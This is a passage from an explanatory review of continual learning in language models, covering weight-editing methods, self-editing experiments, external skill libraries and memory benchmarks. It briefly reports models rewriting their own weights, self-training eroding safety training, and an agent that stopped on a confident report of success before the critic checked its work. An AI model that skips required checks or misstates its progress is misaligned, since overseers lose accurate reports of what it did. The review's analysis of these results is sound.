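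*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that in programming and mathematics, adapters usually learned the new material less well than full training but kept more of the model's other abilities. Using a separate adapter for each job also avoids interference, but it prevents what the system learns in one job from improving another, as cumulative learning requires.

### Networks that learn as they read

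All these methods still treat training as a separate event. Titans, an architecture that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google Research introduced in *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time*, has a memory module whose weights change while the model reads. The module is a small network that learns to associate keys with values, both of which the model computes from the text. For each new piece of text, it measures how badly it predicted the value from the key. The gradient of that error is its measure of surprise. With $M_t$ for the module's weights after step $t$, the update is

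$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \rho_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error on the text $x_t$, and $\rho_t$ sets how strongly the module responds to it. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries over some of the recent surprise, so the module also stores the text just after an unexpected event. The factor $1-\alpha_t$ makes old contents fade. The model learns beforehand, in ordinary training, how to set $\rho_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the text.

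Titans could find facts in inputs of more than two million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that the memory module consistently helped but that the full design did not always beat established models. These tests involve one long input at a time. To learn across months of work, the system would have to save the memory module between sessions, and the module's capacity is limited.

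The same group generalised the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). In a standard language model, the context changes with every token, but the weights never change after training. Nested Learning treats a model as a set of learning processes, one inside another, that update at different rates. In the test architecture, called Hope, some blocks update often and others rarely, so that a fast block can absorb recent details while a slow one keeps what has held up for longer. This is an appealing answer to the conflict between stability and plasticity. However, the models had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests covered language modelling and long inputs, not learning over years of work.

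### A model that writes its own lessons

Titans adjusts itself by a fixed rule. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let the model choose its own training material. Their method, SEAL, has an inner and an outer loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes study material about it, such as a list of its implications. In other tasks it also chooses training settings.
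2. The researchers train an adapter on this material.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If its answers improved, the original model receives a reward for having written that material, and so learns to write more of the same kind.

A seven-billion-weight model answered 32.7% of such questions before any training, and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on study material the model had written raised the score to 39.7% without the outer loop and 47.0% after two rounds of it. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. The model therefore learned far more from rewritten text than from the original passage, and the outer loop made it better at rewriting.

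But SEAL does not yet accumulate much. It discards the adapted weights after each episode, as Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Editing*. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one update after another, accuracy on the earlier passages fell. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers to compute its reward, and few people get those at work. And self-training can erode a model's safety training along with its other knowledge.

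### Language models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, several groups changed models' weights without training them. Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, write new values for the weights of other networks itself. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a small Qwen model, about 0.016%, and that the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

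Before the edit, the small model often fell into loops, repeating itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the model's internal activity and removed that direction from two layers. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites critics who say the gain shrinks sharply when the method for sampling the model's words is changed. The edit taught the model no mathematics, and much of the 40-point rise therefore reflects ability that it already had but could not show.

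In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model edit its own weights. They gave it access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a limited number of test runs. In one session, the model compared its internal activity on answers that it finished with its activity on answers that hit the length limit, tried several edits, and tested each against the unedited model. The best session raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems not used in any session.

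That was one of eight sessions. The model withdrew in five of them, three times because no edit had passed its own tests and twice after a final check on reserved problems. The other three produced gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

Each of the eight sessions began from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one, so the gains did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, but the sessions differed only in their random seed, so the three gains came in rising order by chance. Three edits of different quality can come in six orders, and only one of them rises throughout.

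The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in all 48 layers of a certain type. It also cut the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6% to 26.1%. That 7.5-point drop is large enough to account for the whole 6.6-point gain.

Smaller models in the same family failed to do this. The two-billion-weight model made no edit and described itself as a text model without weights it could change. The four-billion one repeatedly made edits that left it unable to solve anything, then withdrew them. The nine-billion one submitted its edit, and its score fell from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The 27-billion model also withdrew its edit when it had the same limit on answer length, and succeeded only when shorter answers let it run more tests.

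The researchers also gave the large model a damaged copy of itself that could solve nothing. The model found the damaged matrix among those of 64 layers and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 other matrices. This repair raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55%. The model had located the fault but overestimated how far it extended, and its other 19 changes together lowered accuracy.

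### Do the gains build on one another?

In two other papers, each edit starts from the result of the last, which is closer to cumulative learning. In each generation of Zhang and Li's experiment, the model proposed eight edits in separate sessions, each in the low-rank form $W + BA$. The edit that did best on 500 hidden problems went permanently into the weights, and the edited model then proposed the next eight. Over five generations, accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

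With four answers per problem, that is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for this gain. Fan and colleagues' test had nearly as many problems and twice as many answers to each, and its margin was about 1.5 points either way, so a gain of 1.45 could easily be chance. The third generation gained two answers on the hidden problems, and the fifth added nothing. Picking the best of eight candidates on the same problems every time will also produce some apparent progress by luck. Putting random edits of the same size through the same selection would show how much.

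*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that does household tasks in a text simulation. The agent works by "day" and edits its weights by "night". Over four nights it kept one edit, from the second night, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. This result is more solid, with 48 fresh runs of each task. The later nights only preserved the gain, although the paper describes the process as "multi-round" self-improvement. The edit again dealt with replies that ran on too long, here before the agent had chosen an action.

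| Experiment | Before and after | Edits kept | Did later edits add to earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra edits a small Qwen model | 7.9% to 48.1% | One | Only one edit |
| 27-billion-weight model edits itself | 57.2% to 63.8% | Three in eight sessions | No, every session restarted |
| Five generations of merged edits | 76.30% to 77.75% | Four | Perhaps, within the margin of error |
| Household agent | 41.6% to 45.2% | One in four nights | No, only one edit kept |

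In the three experiments whose edits are known in detail, the edit mainly stopped a model from giving overlong answers. This repair is useful but can only be made once, which may be why later rounds of editing added so little. Patel's editors improved by learning things they had not known. Showing the same in a model would require an edit that supplies knowledge or a skill the model lacked even with unlimited time to answer, and then a second edit that builds on what the first supplied.

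### What others have reproduced

Many groups have used and reproduced replay, EWC and low-rank adapters, but the weight-editing results are only weeks old. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking the MIT work and confirmed that Astra can write small networks from scratch. Its networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original. The team did not rerun the edit of the Qwen model, and nobody has yet published an independent replication of the three self-editing experiments.

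Their extra tests suggest a limit on writing weights this way. Two models translated Astra's Breakout network back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested, so Astra had in effect written a program and expressed it as weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reached the same conclusion with unpublished games whose rules the models received. Recognising handwritten digits has no such simple program, and Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy on that task. A method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82%, and ordinary training got 97%. People use neural networks mostly for problems like this one, where no simple program exists. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for these skills, found that models also lack the precision to patch a large network without damaging its other abilities.

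No frontier developer has announced a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as customers use it. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described training a model once and then freezing it as normal practice. The nearest commercial case is Cursor's coding model, which is retrained frequently, but customers use a fixed version between updates. A practical reason for caution is that if the weights changed separately for each customer, the developer would have to store and test a different model for each one, rather than one set of weights for millions of people.

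## The case for storing skills outside the weights

On the third view of cumulative learning, every customer uses the same fixed model, and the system saves what it learns in a growing store of notes, procedures and programs outside the model.

Most of the reasons for storing skills outside the weights are advantages of text. A person can read a file of what an agent has learned and correct one line without changing the rest. A company can copy the file to another agent. A better model released later can also read the file, whereas a weight update made for one model is useless to a model of a different design. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *SimSkill* that a file can cite the evidence for each claim. Adding a file also leaves the model's original abilities intact, although a bad or misplaced note can still mislead it.

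### Voyager and the skill-library loop

The best-known early example is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023. It used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into better and better tools. Voyager kept a skill library, a store of programs that it had written itself, and most later systems follow roughly the same loop:

1. **Attempt a task.** To make a stone pickaxe, Voyager wrote a short program to control its character.
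2. **Check the result.** The game returned error messages, and a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was not, Voyager revised the program, for up to four rounds.
3. **Distil a procedure.** Voyager kept the final program. Later systems also write down when a method works and how it can fail.
4. **Store it** with a description in words.
5. **Retrieve it.** For each new task, Voyager looked up the five programs whose descriptions fitted best.
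6. **Combine it with others.** A program for making an iron pickaxe can call older ones for mining and smelting.
7. **Choose what to practise next.** GPT-4 proposed a task slightly beyond what the character could already do.

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made its first wooden tools 15.3 times faster than the next-fastest agent and its first iron tools 6.4 times faster. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, and it did so in one of three runs. The researchers had to adapt the other agents, which were not designed for Minecraft. The game suits Voyager's method unusually well, because success is easy to check and GPT-4's training data included a great deal about Minecraft.

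### Working out unfamiliar software

Later systems apply the loop to professional software. *CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for materials science and chemistry whose memory holds skills, past experience and the user's preferences. The agent adapts an earlier solution when a request is easy. For harder requests, it searches the web for documentation and example code, then writes and runs a program. If the program fails, three debugging agents try different repairs at the same time, and another agent picks the best result.

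With GPT-5, CASCADE solved 93.3% of attempts at 116 research tasks, against 35.4% for a version that could write and run its code only once. A simpler agent that could only search the web and fix its own errors reached 89.7%, though CASCADE's lead over it was wider with weaker models and averaged 17.5 points across the nine models that Huang and colleagues tested. CASCADE has the parts of a cumulative learner, but the researchers switched off all its memory tools for this test, so nothing it learned on one task could help it with the next. Its score therefore shows only how well it can master an unfamiliar package within a single task.

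### Choosing what to keep and what to practise

GenericAgent, released in April 2026 by a joint laboratory of Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology and Fudan University, operates a computer's browser, files and command line. It adds a lesson to long-term memory only after confirming the lesson by running something, a policy its developers summarise as "No Execution, No Memory". The memory has four layers: a short index, verified facts, procedures, and raw records of past sessions. Only the index is always in the model's context. It lists the kinds of knowledge stored but not their content, so it stays short as the other layers grow.

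The agent can also practise when nobody is using it. To choose a task, it scores each candidate on breadth $B$, depth $D$, utility $U$ and innovation $I$, with these starting weights:

$$S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I$$

The model estimates utility and innovation itself, on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two come from counts:

$$B = 10\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{n}{\bar n+1}\right), \qquad D = 10\,\frac{u}{u_{\max}+1}$$

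Here $n$ is the number of skills in the candidate's category, $\bar n$ is the average number per category, $u$ is how often the agent has used the skill, and $u_{\max}$ is the count for its most-used skill. Breadth therefore favours categories with few skills, and depth favours improving skills that the agent uses often.

Suppose the candidate is a better way to read scanned invoices. Its category has 2 skills, and the average is 7, so $B = 7.5$. The agent has used its current method 9 times and its most-used skill 19 times, so $D = 4.5$. If the model estimates $U = 8$ and $I = 5$, the total is $2.25 + 0.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 6.55$.

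The agent later compares these scores with actual use. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the result fewer than three times in 30 days, it cuts by 10% the weight of the dimension that contributed most to the score. If a task scored below 5 and the result proved popular, it raises that weight by 10%. With the starting weights, the first correction can't apply to a skill the agent has never used, because such a skill has $D = 0$ and can score at most 8.0. The developers concede that they don't yet have enough long-term data to show that the adjustment works.

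On a benchmark of tasks that depend on earlier ones, GenericAgent solved every task using 241,000 tokens, while Claude Code, running the same model, solved 75% using 814,000. But the two agents differ in much more than memory. When GenericAgent repeated a data-downloading job five times, each time in a new session, it became faster and used fewer tokens, while three other agents stayed roughly level. This is learning from experience, though repeating the same job is the easiest kind of reuse.

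### Keeping a growing library in order

SimSkill, from September 2026, learns to use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Five core skills, written as plain-language instructions, control it:

- *learn* runs the practice loop and asks a "curriculum agent" to find a gap in the library and propose the next task;
- *infer* carries out a task, with up to three attempts, each judged by a separate critic agent;
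- *memory-retrieve* selects at most ten relevant items by their short descriptions;
- *memory-ingest* turns a finished task into new or revised entries;
- *memory-lint* looks for duplicates, errors and broken links across the library.

SimSkill keeps a full record of every attempt, including failures. It uses these records to write skills, which explain how to do something and may include scripts, and knowledge pages, which state facts about the simulator. In about 80 hours of practice, it went from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages, and it revised entries 261 times.

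In one maintenance pass, the agent found two scripts that added up a running total at every time step and so counted the same events repeatedly. It corrected both scripts and the page that explained the output. Reusing a skill can also expose faults. While using a map-downloading script for a different task, the agent found and fixed a bug that appeared only west of Greenwich, where longitudes are negative and the program treated the minus sign as the start of a command option.

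Liu and colleagues then froze the library and gave it to three other models, using two sets of 40 new tasks. They compared the full system with plain Claude Code running the same model:

| Model | First set, plain | First set, SimSkill | Harder set, plain | Harder set, SimSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

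The full system also includes the critic and the retries, so these numbers combine the effects of the library and better checking.

However, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did most of the practice that produced the library. The gains for DeepSeek and Qwen are good evidence that written skills can move between models, which is one of the main claims for storing skills as text, though GLM's results show that this transfer can fail. The gains are weaker evidence that a model improves through its own experience, because DeepSeek and Qwen may have benefited from notes written by a more capable model. Liu and colleagues did not report how Opus 5 itself performs with and without the library.

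### From a rejected attempt to a harder task

Readers can follow one skill over time in SimSkill's records. The library already contained a procedure for finding good settings with a limited number of simulation runs. The curriculum agent then found that no stored skill controlled traffic lights by predicting which cars would arrive, and it proposed this as a task.

The first attempt ran without errors, but the critic rejected it because the agent had tested its controller with only one minimum green time, an arbitrary eight seconds. The controller usually switched as soon as this limit allowed, so the result depended as much on the setting as on the method. A fresh agent then received the criticism, tried a range of minimum green times, and found no clear advantage for predictive control. The critic accepted this second attempt.

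SimSkill still learned from the task. It wrote a new skill for building such controllers and updated the limited-runs skill to require testing the important settings across plausible values before comparing controllers. A maintenance pass then checked the changed entries and found nothing to repair.

The agent used the limited-runs skill again in one of the harder test tasks, this time with DeepSeek as the model. It had to estimate 240 traffic flows from 24 roadside counts and a few travel times, using only 15 simulation runs. It retrieved five skills and two knowledge pages. The limited-runs skill gave it the idea of building an approximation of the simulator that takes little compute, and searching with that instead. It used twelve runs to build the approximation and three to test the answers. The library had no suitable statistical method, so the agent wrote one. The critic accepted the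 first attempt, and all six observations held back for testing fell within the predicted ranges, although the fit to the other counts was poor at peak times.

The agent reused the skill in a harder setting, but it was the general strategy that shaped its solution. Liu and colleagues do not say that the rule from the rejected attempt contributed to the success. They could test whether it mattered by deleting the rule and running the task again.

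SimSkill lost another lesson entirely when the session ended. The agent had assumed that SUMO could not simulate a shared fleet of bicycles, and over three attempts the critic showed that the agent's reasons were wrong. The agent concluded that the simulator might support features missing from its notes, and it chose later tasks more carefully. It could not keep this lesson because SimSkill cannot change its own core skills. In the notation introduced earlier, SimSkill can update the stored material $s$ but not the learning procedure $U$.

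### What products do now

SimSkill runs on Claude Code, which already supplies much of what it needs. A project can include an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, that describes the project's purpose, where things are, and which formats to use. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads a similar file, AGENTS.md. A Claude Code skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description of when to use the skill, and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. The agent chooses a skill by its description and opens the rest only when it needs to.

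People already share these files. One public repository offers a CLAUDE.md file based on the programmer Andrej Karpathy's observations about the mistakes coding models make. A person noticed those mistakes, and the agent only reads the advice. Chatbots can also retrieve saved information about a user in later sessions. But Liu and colleagues observe that most deployed agents with lasting memory accumulate records to look up, without turning them into reusable procedures. The file formats do not require an agent to test a lesson before saving it, so the surrounding system has to do the checking.

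Written instructions are also less binding than program code. In trials with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, SimSkill sometimes treated a confident report of success as the end of the job and stopped before the critic had checked anything or the system had saved a record. Liu and colleagues suggest adding ordinary code that prevents SimSkill from finishing until every required step is done.

### Lambert's case against a special solution

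Nathan Lambert doubts that AI needs a special solution to continual learning. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his August 2025 reply to Patel, he agrees that language models do not learn as people do, but he thinks copying people is the wrong goal. He compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are now developing the Wright brothers' machine into a Boeing 737.

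Lambert argues that human work depends on a great deal of context and quick thinking, and that language models are getting better at both. They already pick up subtle context quickly, and he had found ChatGPT's memory much improved. He expected this to start to seem magical with the models released over the 18 months to early 2027. Lambert also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. One difference is that learning persists, whereas an agent can adapt very well and lose everything when the session ends. Lambert's argument therefore depends on memory and long contexts to carry the lessons forward.

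In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies pay for special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if the companies were close to building a learner that could pick up such skills on the job. This is suggestive, but a company might still prefer to teach Excel once, for all its customers, even if each copy of the model could learn it on its own.

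The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes in support of Lambert, makes the more modest claim that models at roughly today's level would transform the world even without continual learning. That could be true even if Lambert is wrong about scaling.

Lambert's position also gives a reason to doubt that systems like SimSkill will stay useful as models improve. The SimSkill paper cites Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use more computation eventually beat systems built on hand-crafted knowledge, as a reason to let the agent collect its own knowledge of traffic. But people also designed the critic, the three kinds of memory and the maintenance rules, and a better model might need none of them. Repeating the SimSkill comparison with each new generation of models would help to settle this. If Lambert is right, SimSkill's advantage over a plain agent with simple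 notes should shrink.

### Ideas that depend on one another

The main objection to storing everything outside the weights, raised by Byrnes, is that language models may handle many interrelated new ideas poorly when those ideas exist only in their context. SimSkill's limit of ten retrieved items suits tasks that need a few procedures at a time, but it would not suit a subject in which almost everything depends on everything else. *Why we need continual learning*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, makes the same point as Patel's saxophone example and adds that genuine discovery may also require changes to the weights.

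Byrnes objected partly that a network with fixed weights would have to simulate a long period of learning while producing its output. A reader of his essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, replied in a comment that a model produces its output one token at a time and can read back everything it has written so far. It can therefore work through a difficult subject in many steps, and reinforcement learning can make it better at doing so.

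Another reply is that context windows are growing. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* estimates that their length grows 30-fold each year. Someone who takes in 40,000 tokens a day would take in about 44 million in three years, while several models can hold one or two million. At Epoch's rate, context windows would reach that length in about a year, though Epoch warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms. A model also may not use all of a long context well. GenericAgent's developers believe that current models work reliably over only about a tenth of their nominal context length, so they keep its context below 30,000 tokens.

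A skill library can also reduce how much the model has to process at once. After SimSkill combined several procedures into one skill for reconstructing journeys from GPS records, it could use that skill in a later task without repeating the steps inside it. People similarly use a theorem without going through its proof. This works well for procedures with clear inputs and outputs, but it helps less when a problem requires changing the ideas inside the skill, as research often does.

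None of these systems has yet had to learn a skill when the model's weights lacked the background knowledge for it. CASCADE's tests included software too new for most models to have seen in training, so a model can learn a new tool by reading about it. But the chemistry behind the tool was already in its weights. Likewise, when DeepSeek needed a statistical method that SimSkill's library lacked, it could draw on the statistics it had learned in training.

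## Do stored skills help with later tasks, and for how long?

An agent with a skill library can beat a plain agent for reasons unrelated to the library. SimSkill, for example, had a critic and extra attempts as well as its notes. To measure how much accumulated experience helps, a researcher has to run the same agent twice on the same later tasks, once with its library and once with an empty one.

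Both runs also need the same computing budget, because an agent without a skill store could spend the computation needed to read and tidy one on a second attempt. The later tasks must be new, so that the agent can't reuse an old answer, and the sequence must be long enough to show whether the benefit keeps growing, levels off or turns into a disadvantage. Several tests from 2026 include the comparison run, but their sequences are too short to show where the benefit ends.

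### One agent, with and without its history

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) consists of six long tasks built around facts that a model can't know from its training. In one of them, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and reformats some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

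They ran each system once with its history and once with a fresh start on every question. They then expressed the difference as a share of the improvement that was still possible. With $r$ for the average score,

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

If the maximum score is 1, a system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest possible memory, gained 25.4%. Its memory was a full transcript of everything so far, kept in its context window. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it edited itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full transcript but only 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more to run than any other system.

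Even the best system learned unevenly. Its history clearly helped with sales forecasting and mapping radio transmitters, but made almost no difference in poker, epidemiological studies or work on a codebase. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. The plain transcript may also work less well on longer sequences, because an agent can keep everything only while the sequence is short. The longest sequence here had 90 steps, which gave little opportunity to show the benefits of a memory system designed for months of work.

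Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) also held the time budget equal in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Their agents built predictive models for three to five related problems in a row, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, and had 30 minutes for each. One copy of the agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, while the other started each problem without them. A hidden test scored every solution from 0 to 100. The researchers computed the gain from keeping the history on three measures: the score of the first working solution, the score of the final solution, and the best score so far, averaged over the half hour. The last measure is higher when the agent finds good solutions early. The table gives the gains on the last two measures.

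| Agent | Final score without history | Gain in final score | Gain in average score over the half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

A quarter of the way through the budget, the agents with a history led their fresh copies by 24.0 points on average. At the deadline they led by 1.2, and only two of the five were still ahead. Most of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner, about nine minutes sooner for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. Once Qin and colleagues subtracted the head start and the quality of that first solution, no agent with a history improved faster than its fresh copy.

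Experience therefore saved time, but on these problems a fresh agent could mostly catch up within half an hour, though it might not on a problem that takes weeks. The two strongest agents had slightly lower final scores when they kept their history, perhaps because they already do well from scratch. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and when the researchers repeated one of them three times, the gain in final score varied by up to 0.75 points, so differences of less than a point mean little here.

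Another part of the experiment tested whether the content of the memories mattered. Agents started each task in a fresh session and could draw on earlier experiments only through cards summarising them. They got cards from their own related tasks, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solution for three of the four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lowered the average score over the half hour for the same three. Final scores hardly differed for most agents. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. Some of the benefit of a memory may therefore come from general reminders about how to work, and a comparison with an empty store alone could not separate this from the benefit of specific knowledge.

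One result does suggest accumulation. On artificial problems that shared a hidden structure, four of the five agents gained more from their history on every later problem than on the first, though each series had only five problems.

### Longer sequences

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, used sequences of about 100 tasks. They gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, eight different ways to store experience and compared each with the same model without a memory. They also controlled the order. To decide whether one task helps or hinders another, they showed the first to three models as a worked example and checked whether the models then did better or worse on the second. These are some of the average scores when most of the earlier tasks were helpful:

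| Method | What it stores | Programming | Using software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 70.2 | 42.8 |
| AutoSkill | Reusable skills | 73.9 | 42.4 |
| Clin | Rules about causes and effects | 68.9 | 46.3 |
| AWM | Workflows | 65.6 | 42.9 |

AutoSkill was the best method for programming but slightly worse than no memory for using tools, while Clin showed the opposite pattern. Storing workflows lowered programming scores by nearly five points. A company could easily choose a memory system that did well in a published test and find that it made the company's own agent worse.

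Yang and colleagues also repeatedly returned to one task in each sequence to see whether the agent kept what it had learned about it. With the HippoRAG-v2 method, five helpful warm-up tasks raised the score on the repeated programming task by about 17 points. Over the next hundred tasks, most of them unhelpful, the score averaged only 7 points above its starting level. The model's weights never changed. An agent can evidently forget even when it still has every old record, if newer records make it retrieve or act on the wrong ones.

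*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that updated their skill library after every three tasks with agents that kept the original library. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, updating raised the share of ordinary work completed. The task sequences were short and alternated ordinary tasks with malicious ones, so this is only a rough measure of usefulness, but it agrees with the mixed results from *PATH-Bench*.

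Memory methods tend to do better in tests run by their own developers. *Use and Disuse* (2026), which introduces the Hippocam method, extends two series from 150 to 300 tasks and finds higher accuracy at about 10% lower cost per task in the later half. However, only the three methods leading at task 150 continued to task 300. *MemGuard* (2026) follows a single memory bank as it grows and finds that the new method is level with its rivals at first but later needs fewer steps per task. Both results fit the idea that the benefits of experience appear late, but neither has been independently replicated yet.

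The largest test cannot measure how much experience helps. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and every agent works through them in one long series. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels even with feedback and a second attempt. It passed the first level in 86% of tasks and all five in 23%. Because a failure at any level ends the task, the share cannot rise from one level to the next, so this drop does not by itself show a failure to build on earlier work. Among the tasks where the system reached a given level, it passed 66% at level two, 69% at level three, 85% at level four and 70% at level five. Measuring how much its notes helped would require clearing them before each task and running the series again, as the benchmark's developers acknowledge.

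### Skills written by people and skills written by agents

There is much stronger evidence that a good written procedure can help a model with fixed weights. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and cybersecurity. Each task had an automatic check and a set of human-written skills for that kind of work, which could not contain the answers. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering and mathematics, where models have probably seen more in training. Sets of up to three skills worked better than exhaustive ones.

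Li and colleagues also asked three of the agents to write their own skills. The agents scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower with these skills than with none. Skills written by people raised the same agents' scores by between 18.2 and 24.8 points.

This result is weaker evidence against cumulative learning than it looks, because the agents wrote the skills before attempting the task, so nothing in them came from experience. The agents could only write down what they already knew, and the writing took effort away from the task. Li and colleagues read the records and found that some agents never opened the files they had written, while others followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. Voyager and SimSkill avoid part of this problem by trying a procedure before they save it.

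The size of the loss is also uncertain. In the first version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered the average by only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the tasks, instructions and supplied skills have changed between versions, so their scores are not directly comparable. The difference therefore need not mean that newer models write worse skills. That paper also uses SkillLearnBench, a benchmark that groups tasks into families, so an agent can practise on some tasks in a family and write a skill, which is then tested on the others.

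Even expert advice can make agents perform worse. *SoK* reports that the supplied skills lowered agents' scores on 16 of 84 tasks in the first version of SkillsBench, in one case by 39.3 points. The largest losses came on tasks the model already did well without help, where the skills contradicted what it would have done.

### Finding the right skill in a growing library

In SkillsBench, agents usually found the relevant skill because each task came with only a few. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of the same tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. At first the agent was told to read the right skills, then it could decide for itself whether to read them, and then they were mixed with irrelevant ones. Performance fell substantially over these steps, although the right skills were always available. In the hardest versions, the agent had to search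 a collection of 34,000 skills.

How fast performance falls as a skill library grows depends heavily on how the agent looks for skills. If it has to choose from a list in its context, problems can start while the library is still small. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that GPT-4o and its smaller version, both from 2024, chose correctly more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that performance dropped between one skill and ten, then changed little. The models' more common error was failing to notice that any skill applied; they seldom picked the wrong one.

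Larger libraries need a search program that passes a few candidate skills to the model, which keeps token use down. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), an agent that loaded the whole library used an average of 1.9 million tokens with 500 skills and 5.8 million with 2,000, while agents that searched stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 million. Searching also makes accuracy less dependent on library size. *SkillOps* (2026) found that, between 200 and 2,000 skills, one method's accuracy fell by about four percentage points for every thousand skills added, while another's hardly changed.

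Skill libraries don't seem to stop being useful at any fixed size. In *CaSKG* (2026), one model did best with 1,000 skills and another with 500. *SkillZip* (2026) tested libraries of up to 100,000 skills and found that an older search method's rate of picking a similar but wrong skill rose from 8.5% to 48.2% as the library grew, while its own method's performance declined much more slowly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that the size at which performance starts to decline depends on search quality, description length and how much the skills overlap.

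In these experiments, the researchers enlarged the library themselves and kept the test tasks the same, so they measured how well an agent copes with a large collection of skills. An agent that wrote its own two thousand skills would have many near-duplicates, which are the hardest to tell apart, but its library would also fit its work much better than a random collection.

### Loss of plasticity

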